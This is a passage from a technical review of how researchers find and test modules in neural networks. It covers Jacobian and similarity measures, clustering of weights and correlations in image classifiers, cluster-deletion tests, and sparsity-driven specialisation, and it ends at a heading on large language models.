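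Trained transformers also funnel perturbations into a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that perturbations at the start emerged in effectively about seven independent directions, out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, another open model, training cut the number from about 326 to about 42. If only one direction survived, every perturbation would be divided among the units in the same proportions, wherever it began, and every partition would score exactly zero. Seven directions can preserve some information about where a perturbation started, but effects over a few layers are probably a better guide to modules than effects over all of them.

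### Networks that repeat a map

The method applies to recurrent networks without changes, because the same units update one another with the same weights at every step. Both runs only need the same sequence of inputs, so that they differ only in the nudge. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) describes a small language model of this type, which applies the same self-attention repeatedly. The model's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow, was about 0.2 per step, which means they grew by about 22% each step. At that rate, a nudge of 0.0001 takes 47 steps to grow to 1, compared with about 14 in the strongly chaotic maps, so derivatives would describe its spread for longer.

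Looped language models also apply the same map repeatedly, because they reuse a shared block of layers. In Huginn, the looped model studied in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), the block receives the input again on every pass, and its state tends to approach a fixed point, where further passes change almost nothing. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes such models as searches for a fixed point that are cut short, though a trained model may not meet the condition that guarantees convergence.

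A fixed point adds a new restriction to the time sweep. Near a stable fixed point, nudges shrink on every pass, and the pattern that shrinks most slowly eventually makes up nearly all of what remains. If there is only one such pattern, the shares no longer depend on where the nudge began, and the score falls towards zero. The useful passes are those before this happens, and they may differ between tokens, since some tokens in Huginn settle earlier than others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also describes tokens whose states circle or drift instead of settling.

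Text generation repeats a map on a larger scale, because the model produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again with the same weights. Farid points out that the state is then the whole text, which grows at every step and so never returns to an earlier state. A small nudge usually leaves the next token unchanged, but if it does change a token, everything after it may differ. If the model samples its tokens at random, the runs with and without the nudge need the same random numbers, or they will diverge even if the nudge has no effect.

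Replacing the chosen token with a weighted average of all possible tokens makes the feedback continuous. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies this version in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, while steering its activations. In one case, the most probable tokens repeated a seven-token cycle indefinitely while small differences in the underlying state grew by about 10% per step. An analyst who compared only the text of two runs could therefore miss a perturbation growing inside the model.

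### Modules from layer-to-layer Jacobians

For a feedforward network or transformer, the analyst can use the same graph as perturbation modularity without the long time sweep. The Jacobian between two layers gives the effect of a small change in each earlier unit on each later unit. Dividing the absolute effects of each earlier unit by their total gives the shares that the score needs. With a separate baseline for each pair of layers, the analyst can search for modules that span several layers. Computing the Jacobians is feasible even for large models. Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, each with nearly 17 million entries.

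The analyst averages over inputs instead of starting states, because in a deterministic network the input fixes every activation. The analyst should again take absolute values before averaging, since signed effects can cancel out, as they did for the unit that multiplies u by v. Fernando and Guitchounts used signed averages to calculate the eigenvalues of each layer. Signed averages can reveal an overall tendency to rotate or stretch the stream, but they would be a poor basis for a graph of modules.

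Averaging over inputs, like averaging over starting states, can hide module boundaries that change from one input to another. If a unit works with the duck track on some pictures and with the shadow track on others, computing a separate partition for each group of pictures would reveal the switch.

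## Digit classifiers clustered by what drives units and by what units affect

Jacobians can also measure how alike two units are. Lange and colleagues used them in 2022 to group the units of small image classifiers, and compared the results with groups based on correlated activity in the same networks. They define a module as a cluster of units in one layer with similar functions, whether or not the units interact. Two units can be alike in what drives them (upstream similarity) or in what they affect (downstream similarity), and the two kinds can produce different clusters.

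### Four measures of similarity

The first measure is the size of the covariance between two units' activations. If hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of unit i on image k, h̄ᵢ is its average, and there are K images, then

S_cov(i, j) = (1/(K − 1)) |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)|

The second, input sensitivity, is high when changes to the same pixels move both units:

S_in(i, j) = (1/K) |Σₖ Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)|

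The inner sum runs over the pixels p, and the derivatives are evaluated at image k. Covariance and input sensitivity are upstream measures because neither depends on what happens after the layer.

The other two are downstream measures. Output sensitivity is high when nudges to the two units move the same outputs y_c:

S_out(i, j) = (1/K) |Σₖ Σ_c (∂y_c/∂hᵢ)(∂y_c/∂hⱼ)|

The last measure uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss L, which is the error that training tries to reduce:

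S_hess(i, j) = (1/K) |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

This second derivative measures how much one unit's effect on the loss changes when the other unit changes. Lange and colleagues took the idea from the engineer Hod Lipson, who suggested that the more a part's effect on the whole depends on other parts, the less modular that part is.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides S(i, j) by √(S(i, i) S(j, j)) so that a few highly active units do not dominate. This gives eight measures in all. For covariance, the normalised version is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Input sensitivity corresponds to perturbing the input and the downstream measures correspond to nudging activations, but none of the eight measures involves deleting a unit.

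A layer of four units shows how the measures can differ. Take the duck signal d and the shadow signal s, which correlate at 0.8. Units d1 and d2 copy d, while s1 and s2 copy s. The network has two outputs, the total d1 + s1 and the difference d2 − s2. With a squared-error loss, the normalised similarities are:

| Pair | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity | Loss Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
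| Same input (d1–d2, s1–s2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same output (d1–s1, d2–s2) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither (d1–s2, d2–s1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising Newman's Q groups d1 with d2 and s1 with s2 when applied to input sensitivity, but d1 with s1 and d2 with s2 when applied to either downstream measure. Applied to covariance, it merges all four units, as it merged the two tracks. The four units don't affect one another, because units in the same layer of a feedforward network aren't connected.

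### Finding and comparing clusters

For each measure and each layer, Lange and colleagues removed every unit's similarity to itself and searched for the partition with the highest Q. The search starts with all the units in one group and splits groups in two for as long as Q rises. It then repeatedly reassigns a randomly chosen unit, favouring groups that give a higher Q, and keeps the best partition found.

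They compared two partitions of the same layer using a score that Gates, Wood and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy*. Each unit's score is the number of units that share its cluster in both partitions, including the unit itself, divided by the size of the larger of its two clusters. The overall score is the average over all units, which is 1 for identical partitions.

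Unrelated partitions can get a moderate score. In the four-unit layer, no two units are paired both upstream and downstream, but the score is 0.5 because each unit still matches itself. For 64 units split at random into equal clusters, the expected score is about 0.51 with two clusters and 0.29 with four.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Lange and colleagues added a second test, because very different partitions may score almost equally well. They apply the best partition for one measure to the similarities from another, do the same in reverse, and average the two values of Q. In the four-unit layer, swapping the input-sensitivity and output-sensitivity partitions lowers Q from 0.5 to −0.5, so the two measures do group the units differently.

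### 249 trained networks

The networks classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and ten outputs, one per digit.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, nine for each of 30 regularisation settings. Regularisation constrains a network during training, usually to improve its performance on new data. Nine settings varied an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights, and seven varied an L1 penalty, which grows with their absolute values. The other 14 varied dropout, which switches off units at random during training, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.7. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, leaving 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks for reference, and computed all similarities on images held out of training.

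The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. The paper shows the scores as heat maps and does not give the numbers in the text. The second test confirmed the overall pattern, which also appeared in networks with 256 units per layer and in networks with five hidden layers.

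Perturbing the input gave clusters like those from covariance, but nudging the units themselves gave different ones. The clusters therefore depended on whether a method measured what drives units or what units affect, more than on whether it used correlation or intervention. An analyst who checked correlation clusters only by perturbing inputs might conclude that intervention had confirmed them, although nudging the units would have given different clusters.

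With weak regularisation of any kind, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream and downstream measures agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measures were not normalised. Part of that agreement may come from units that do almost nothing, because a strong L1 penalty can push a unit's weights close to zero, and without normalisation its similarities stay close to zero too.

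### Why input perturbation sides with covariance

The formula for input sensitivity is itself a covariance. Suppose an experimenter adds a small amount of independent noise, with variance σ², to every pixel of an image. If J is the Jacobian of the units with respect to the pixels, a small change δx in the pixels changes the activations by δh ≈ J δx. The covariance of these changes is

E[δh δhᵀ] ≈ J E[δx δxᵀ] Jᵀ = σ² J Jᵀ

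The last step holds because independent noise has no covariance between different pixels. The entry of J Jᵀ for units i and j is the inner sum in the formula for S_in. Input sensitivity is therefore the covariance of the units' responses to pixel noise, averaged over images and divided by σ², with the absolute value taken at the end.

The two upstream measures are parts of the same total. If the experimenter adds noise to every image and computes the covariance of two units over all the noisy images, the result is approximately

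covariance over the original images + σ² × average of J Jᵀ

The covariance measure is the size of the first term, and input sensitivity is the size of the average in the second.

The two measures differ only in what makes the input vary. If units take weighted sums of the pixels with weights W, their covariance over images is W C Wᵀ, where C is the covariance of the pixels in the data. Their covariance over independent input noise of variance 1 is W Wᵀ. Perturbing the input with noise removes dependence that comes from the data and keeps dependence that comes from shared incoming weights. In the four-unit layer, it lowers the similarity between duck and shadow units from 0.8 to 0 and leaves the similarity between d1 and d2 at 1. Neither expression contains the outgoing weights, so the formulas give no reason to expect either measure to agree with a downstream one.

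For two ReLU units in the first hidden layer, input sensitivity simplifies to the absolute dot product of their incoming weights, multiplied by the share of images on which both are active.

Tanner and colleagues have since confirmed the link between covariance and weights in a simple case. They fed random signals through random weights into 100 units and found that the angles between the units' incoming weights closely approximated the covariance of their activity. With two input units, the boundaries between correlation modules fell where an incoming weight changed sign. Clustering by correlation in this case mostly groups units with similar incoming weights, even though the units have not learned any function.

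Removing the data's contribution does not always help. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit usually belong to the same pen stroke. If one unit detects a stroke from the odd-numbered pixels along it and another from the even-numbered ones, they respond almost identically to every real digit. But their input sensitivity as a pair is zero, because noise added independently to each pixel does not move them together. Perturbing whole strokes instead would put them in the same cluster.

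The formulas also suggest why the upstream measures agree only when regularisation is strong. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always blank, so training without a penalty leaves the weights on them at their random starting values. These weights don't affect covariance, but they do affect input sensitivity, because noise in the blank pixels still changes the units' activations. L1 and L2 penalties shrink these weights, which should bring the two measures closer together.

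### Downstream agreement before training

The upstream measures agreed with each other only in trained networks, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. That part of the agreement therefore cannot be evidence that training organised the units into modules.

The formulas may explain most of it. In a ReLU network, the outputs are a linear function of a hidden layer's activations, as long as no later unit switches on or off. Assume that the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, which depends on the probabilities that the network assigns to the digits. If p_c is the probability of digit c, the second derivative is

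∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ = Σ_c p_c (gᵢ(c) − ḡᵢ)(gⱼ(c) − ḡⱼ)

Here gᵢ(c) is the derivative of output c with respect to unit i, and ḡᵢ is its probability-weighted average over the digits. The expression is the covariance of the two units' effects across the ten outputs.

An untrained network typically gives all ten digits similar probabilities. The expression is then about a tenth of the sum in the output-sensitivity formula, with each unit's average effect on the outputs subtracted first. That average does not affect the classification, because raising all ten outputs equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two downstream measures are therefore nearly the same calculation before training, and should give similar clusters even with random weights.

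Training can make the Hessian and output sensitivity differ, because the Hessian gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence. When only two digits are plausible, an image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.99 and 0.01. Output sensitivity does not depend on confidence in this way. In the last hidden layer, it depends only on the outgoing weights and is the same for every image.

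Training also slightly increased the agreement between the upstream and downstream families. Units that respond to similar things may come to have somewhat more similar effects during training, but in these networks the change was too small to make the clusters match.

### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised Q more than the L1 or L2 penalty did, especially on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The L2 penalty also raised Q, though they had expected it to make little difference, and the L1 penalty had a weaker effect than they had predicted.

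The number of clusters hardly changed, so dropout must have increased the contrast between them. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes the units in a cluster near-copies of one another, perhaps so that others can supply the same information when one is switched off. They added that this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, worked out a mechanism for a simplified case, with one output, a squared-error loss and dropout only in the last hidden layer. On average, dropout adds a penalty to the loss:

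R₁ = ((1 − p)/(2np)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aⱼ hⱼ(xᵢ))²

In this formula, p is the probability of keeping a unit, n is the number of training examples, and aⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output. The penalty is smaller when several units share the contribution to the output. If the contributions must add up to 1, their sum of squares is 1 for a single unit, 0.5 for two equal units, and 0.1 for ten equal units. The penalty also discourages units from making different contributions that cancel out, since these raise the sum of squares without changing the output. In an example with two units and a target that one unit could produce, both units end up with incoming weights in the same direction.

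Zhang and Xu found the same tendency in larger networks. In networks with 1,000 hidden units, dropout made the incoming weights cluster around a few directions, while without dropout they stayed close to their random starting values. Training on two examples at a time, which adds a different kind of noise, did not produce the clusters. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct weight directions in ResNet-18, a larger image classifier.

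The digit classifiers had ten outputs and dropout in both hidden layers, so the theory does not strictly cover them. The theory still fits the finding that dropout raised Q most on the upstream measures, because units with parallel incoming weights respond alike to both images and pixel noise. The penalty should also make the outgoing weights of copies alike, since it is lowest when the copies contribute equally. Upstream and downstream measures would therefore agree if the copies were perfect, so their disagreement suggests that the copies in these networks were incomplete.

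Dropout's advantage over the other kinds of regularisation was much smaller in the networks with 256 units per layer. Width alone probably doesn't explain this, because Zhang and Xu found strong clustering with 1,000 units, though on simpler tasks.

Near-copies also complicate intervention tests. If ten copies contribute equally to a signal, deleting one removes only a tenth of it, so each copy can look unimportant. Deleting the whole cluster is a better test of what the cluster does.

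### Similar roles without interaction

All four measures compare the roles of units within a layer, but similar roles are neither necessary nor sufficient for interaction. Two units can detect the same stroke and send their signals to unrelated parts of the network. A unit that detects the upper loop of an 8 and one that detects the lower loop have different inputs, but a later unit may need both. Lange and colleagues say that their method could also cluster several layers together. A cluster could then include units that affect one another, though the measures would still score how similar the units are rather than how much they influence each other.

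The Hessian comes closest to measuring interaction, because it captures whether one unit's effect depends on another. In a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, however, the formula above shows that it reduces to the similarity of the units' effects on the outputs. Two units can have a large second derivative just because both raise the score for the same digit.

Another weakness is that all four formulas take the absolute value after summing over images, so opposite signs can cancel. Two units that act alike on half the images and oppositely on the rest can score zero, as in the product example. This cannot happen for input sensitivity in the first hidden layer, where the sign depends only on the incoming weights, or for output sensitivity in the last hidden layer. It can happen for each of these two measures in the other hidden layer, and for covariance and the Hessian in both layers. The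 earlier remedy of taking absolute values before summing would work for the three derivative measures.

There is also no known correct partition to compare the clusters with. Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution, and the two families may agree better on more structured tasks or in larger networks. They did not delete clusters to test which partition better predicted the resulting damage. Their result therefore shows that the two kinds of similarity differ, but gives no reason to prefer either.

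The search usually found two to six clusters per layer, in both trained and untrained networks. Lange and colleagues suggest that this number reflects the data set more than the training. The study used only one data set, so the number could equally reflect the clustering method.

### Forced clusters and recurrent networks

Later work suggests that digit classification does not require any particular arrangement of units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on MNIST with an extra loss that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. This loss produced sharply separated clusters of response patterns instead of the smooth spread found in ordinary networks. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and standard scores for comparing whole populations of units hardly changed.

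The changes in upstream similarity carried over unevenly to the rest of the network. A measure of how strongly units with the same preferred digit connect to one another rose from 0.28 to 0.50 in the second convolutional layer, but only from 0.077 to 0.086 in the fully connected layer. The overlap between the units that contributed to different digits fell from 0.46 to 0.41 in the fully connected layer. Part of that fall may be automatic, because the estimate of a unit's contribution includes its activation, which the extra loss had made more specific. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that grouping units by their responses identifies causal circuits.

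Lange and colleagues also called for tests on recurrent networks, where feedback could bring upstream and downstream similarity closer together. When Tanner and colleagues disconnected units one at a time, units with more correlated activity tended to have more similar effects. The correlation between these two measures was 0.59 for the simpler of their two tasks and 0.26 for the other, which involved judging two signals.

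This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Tanner and colleagues started the network in many different states, disconnected one unit, and measured how far this moved the next state. Disconnecting a unit usually matters most in states where it is highly active. Two units active in the same states will therefore tend to have similar effects by this measure, even if they push the network in different directions. Comparing direction as well as distance would be a fairer test of downstream similarity.

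Their evidence on incoming connections is more direct. In the network that judged two signals, the similarity of two units' weights from the input correlated at 0.51 with the correlation in their activity. Tanner and colleagues found the same relationship in brain scans, using connections from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. The similarity of two cortical regions' connections from it correlated with the correlation in their activity at 0.5 in lightly anaesthetised mice and 0.26 in humans. Shared inputs therefore help explain modules in correlated activity in brains too, though in humans they leave most of the pattern unexplained.

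A stricter approach is to group units only if both their inputs and their outputs are similar. *Multi state neurons* (2025) does this for the wiring of the fruit fly brain, by multiplying the similarity of two neurons' inputs by the similarity of their outputs. Of 8,000 randomly chosen neurons, about 7,500 had no partner with a product above 0.6, although a few groups contained up to 100 similar neurons. A low product does not show whether the inputs or the outputs differed, but a partition that required this much similarity in both would leave most of the fly's neurons on their own.

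## Image classifiers tested by deleting clusters

A year before Lange and colleagues published their comparison, a group at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley tested clusters in other image classifiers. The group defined the clusters by either connection weights or correlated activity, then deleted them one at a time. Few other studies have used the same causal test on both correlation clusters and clusters found another way.

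### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) began by turning each trained network into a graph, using only its weights. Each node is a neuron, and the strength of the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is instead a channel, the output of one filter.

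This graph is built without data, so a common input cannot merge two tracks. For the duck-and-shadow network, its only edges are a1–a2 and b1–b2. However, weights can mislead in another way, because doubling a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the unit's edges but not the network's outputs.

Filan and colleagues scored a partition into k clusters by its normalised cut:

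n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of edges leaving cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the summed strength of its neurons. Dividing the score by k gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary, so a lower score means a better division into clusters.

Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem, because finding the partition with the lowest score is too slow for large graphs. Spectral clustering builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian from the edge weights and uses its first k eigenvectors as k coordinates for each neuron. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm groups the neurons that lie close together. The analyst must choose k in advance, and Filan and colleagues mostly used 12.

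Any uneven set of weights can be partitioned in some way that looks better than chance, so as a control the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times per network, and clustered the shuffled networks. Unlike Newman's baseline, this shuffling keeps each layer's weights but not each neuron's total connection strength.

Small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with 90% of their weights pruned, were reliably but only slightly more clusterable than their shuffles. In a check with ten clusters, about 71% of a cluster's edge weight crossed its boundary, compared with 74% in the shuffles. Dropout lowered the figure to 67%. With two clusters, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles.

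Convolutional networks gave less consistent results. Pruning did not make small networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was usually more clusterable than its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. But six existing classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, were each more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles, even without pruning.

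### Deleting clusters and random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters matter to the network. They built one graph from the weights and another from activity, in which each edge is the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activations. They clustered each graph twice, once across the whole network and once layer by layer, which gave four partitions per network. Before testing, they split any whole-network cluster that spanned several layers into one piece per layer.

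To delete a cluster, they set every weight into or out of its neurons to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on test images. They then did the same for 19 random groups of equal size from the same layer. If the cluster is nothing special, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. Hod and colleagues turned each rank into a number p, from 0.025 for the most damaging to 0.975 for the least, and combined the n clusters in a network:

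F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Random groups would score 0.98 on average. The maximum score, 3.69, requires that deleting each cluster do more damage than deleting any of its 19 random groups. A score of 1.5 could arise if this were true of about a fifth of the clusters and the rest were no different from random groups.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
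|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.89 | 1.66 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.31 |

VGG is a family of convolutional networks. All the scores except 1.10 are significantly above 0.98. Clustering by weights did better in the fully connected networks and VGG-16, clustering by correlations did better in the small convolutional networks, and the other two rows show no consistent difference. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference overall, though they had thought that clusters based only on weights might be worse because they use no information from running the network.

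In 13 of the 20 cases, the average cluster did less damage than the average random group. In the CIFAR-10 networks, clusters from the whole weight graph had a significant score of 1.50 but did only about half as much damage as random groups. An unusual number of these clusters must have ranked near the top while many others did little harm, so a passing score does not mean that the typical cluster was important. The clearest success was VGG-16, where clusters from the whole weight graph did roughly 1.5 times as much damage as random groups, and correlation clusters drawn layer by layer did about 1.1 times as much.

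### How a true module can fail the test

A small example shows why clusters might fall at both extremes. Suppose a layer has two duck units and two shadow units, and the network needs both counts to work out the answer. If it loses either count, it guesses and is right half the time.

Suppose either duck unit can supply the duck count on its own, and either shadow unit can supply the shadow count. Deleting both duck units then reduces accuracy to 50%, while deleting one duck unit and one shadow unit doesn't reduce it, so the duck pair, which is a true module, passes the test. If each count instead needs both of its units, deleting the duck pair still reduces accuracy to 50%, but deleting a mixed pair destroys both counts and reduces it to 25%. The duck pair then fails, because deleting it does less damage than deleting a mixed pair. The test therefore favours clusters whose members can replace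 one another over clusters whose members are all indispensable.

Hod and colleagues recognised that redundant neurons, which dropout encourages, might explain their results, so they retrained the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty. Three of the four partitions still scored between 1.27 and 1.76, and deleting one of their clusters now did slightly more damage on average than deleting a random group. The fourth, layer-by-layer clustering of the weights, scored 0.94. Dropout is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though networks can develop redundant neurons without it.

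The test is also poor at showing where a cluster's boundary belongs. Swapping one unit in a cluster of near-copies for an outside unit leaves most of the signal in the cluster, so both versions would probably pass. Merging the duck and shadow tracks might not count against a partition either. In a large layer with many other signals, deleting a merged cluster of redundant duck and shadow units removes both counts completely, while deleting a random group of the same size removes only part of each. The equal performance of correlation clusters is therefore weak evidence that common input didn't misplace their boundaries.

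The test checks whether deleting a cluster harms the network more than deleting an arbitrary group of neurons does. A failure is evidence against that claim, while a pass supports it but leaves many other partitions possible. Hod and colleagues recommend using their method to screen for groups of neurons that deserve closer study.

The researchers also trained networks on a task with a known division, adding two digits shown side by side and reporting the last digit of the sum. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, whether the clustering used weights or correlations. This supports both methods, but the task is an easy case for correlation because the researchers chose the two digits independently. Pairs of digits that tended to occur together would be a harder test, closer to the example of the ducks and shadows.

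### Damage to particular classes

If a cluster has a distinct function, deleting it might hurt some classes of image much more than others. For each deletion, Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the worst-affected and least-affected classes. In all 20 cases, deleting clusters produced a smaller average gap than deleting random groups. Only the two weight partitions of the CIFAR-10 networks had an unusual number of clusters whose deletion produced large gaps.

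Results were better in another test, in which the researchers generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible and compared the response with that of random groups. The clusters usually responded more strongly, which suggests that their neurons detect related features. In the CIFAR-10 networks, correlation partitions scored 2.34 and 2.67 on the same scale as before, while weight partitions scored 1.46 and 1.00. This comparison inherently favours correlation partitions, since one image can more easily excite neurons that tend to be active together.

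A class may simply be the wrong unit of function to look for. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need individual units that respond mainly to one class. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average index to the training loss, so that they could push selectivity up or down in the whole network.

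Reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2% in ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. Increasing selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every network and data set tested. A further check showed that the networks had not just kept the same selectivity in combinations of units.

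Leavitt and Morcos changed the training because they wanted to know whether a network could learn to do without selective units. Deleting a unit shows only what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on it. But a network trained to avoid selectivity is a different network, so their result does not show that selective units are unimportant in an ordinary one. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that deleting selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the unit's preferred class. Gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged, so a test based on overall accuracy can miss the effect.

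### Sparse connections and separate functions

Clusters in the weights are structural modules, which are defined by connections alone, whereas a functional module is one that performs a distinct function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks in which they could control structural modularity and measure functional modularity.

Each network had two groups of 100 recurrent units, and each group saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits. Which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. All the connections inside the groups were present, along with a fraction p of the possible connections between them, so Newman's score for the two groups was

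Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

This is 0 when every connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0. The researchers measured specialisation by how much more closely each group was tied to its own digit than to the other. For three separate measures of this, they retrained a small output layer to read each digit from one group, counted the weights in each group that were useful for each digit, and used correlations in activity.

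With the retraining and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups were present. With the weight measure, it rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4. A Q of 0.35 passes Newman's rule of thumb for a good division, but it was compatible with little or no specialisation. At that value, about 15% of all connections run between the groups. In the pruned digit classifiers, about two-thirds or more of a cluster's edge weight crossed its boundary. These networks differ in architecture and number of clusters, but weight clusters with so much of their edge weight crossing their boundaries are poor evidence of separate functions.

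The follow-up by Béna and Goodman (2025), *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used groups of 25 units and added a deletion test. They trained one output layer to read both digits from both groups, silenced one group, and measured which digit the network then classified less accurately. Specialisation was again weak, even when Q was above 0.4. It also fell when the two digits were often the same, since each group's input then gave a lot of information about the other's digit. Common input can therefore make functions less separate, as well as making separate functions look alike. Smaller groups specialised more, apparently because neither had enough units to process both digits.

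Specialisation also changed while the network was running. When groups had many connections between them, their specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. A deletion test could therefore support a division into modules at one moment and contradict it later.

Sparsity throughout a network can also encourage its parts to take on separate functions. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers to perform five calculations on the same pair of binary numbers. They silenced each weight in turn to measure its effect on each calculation. For each calculation, they then ran the network with only the quarter of the weights that had the most effect. Networks trained with a strong L1 penalty kept nearly all of their accuracy on that calculation and lost accuracy on the others.

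Some of that selectivity is automatic, because each calculation had its own outputs and the selection included the weights leading to them. Removing those weights was bound to harm that calculation. The hidden layers provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues scored how far the effects of each weight in these layers were concentrated on one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained largely shared. A weight could also serve several calculations, so the method does not divide the weights into non-overlapping groups.

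### Networks trained into clusters

Filan and colleagues also tried to encourage clusters in small networks by penalising eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian during training, since low eigenvalues allow a low n-cut. In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. It also lowered the n-cut in unpruned networks, but these were on average less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves.

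In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues used a more direct reward, a score C that measures the share of squared weight lying inside clusters. When they used spectral clustering to split an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, C was only 0.6, where random clusters would give 0.5. They then arbitrarily assigned units to four equal blocks and trained networks to raise C for those blocks.

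They silenced one block to test whether the network needed it for a task, and silenced all the others to test whether it was enough by itself. In the CIFAR-10 network, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But arbitrary blocks in a network trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes, so the truck block alone doesn't show that the training method worked. In Gemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialised with or without the reward, and the model with separate blocks performed worse.

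The training did produce smaller circuits. A circuit here is the set of connections left after an automated search removes those a task does not need. For CIFAR-10 classes, circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average. The reward discouraged only 1,024 connections between blocks, about 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing those connections cannot account for the difference. The small number may also help explain why the training did not increase specialisation, since the blocks' signals could still mix elsewhere in the network.

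The reinforcement-learning study *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* found modules with clearer functions in much smaller networks, which learned to move an agent around a grid. The researchers laid the units out on a plane, penalised long connections during training, and then pruned most of the weights. To find modules, they applied the Louvain algorithm to the weights and, separately, to correlations in activity. They then merged modules from the weight partition whenever this raised the sum of the share of weight inside modules and the adjusted Rand score, which measures agreement with the correlation partition. Because the merging was partly chosen to increase this agreement, a high final score is not independent support for the modules.

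Interventions were used only after the modules had been found, to identify what each one did. Setting all of one module's parameters to −50 reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. In a less strongly penalised network, the reductions were 91% for one module and only 42% for the other. Some of this reduction is probably automatic, because the modules extend to the outputs that select the moves. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still steered competently. This is a stronger sign that the modules are independent. Applying the same change to random groups of equal size would show how much the effects depend on where the module boundaries lie.

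## Modules in large language models from co-activation and from causal effect

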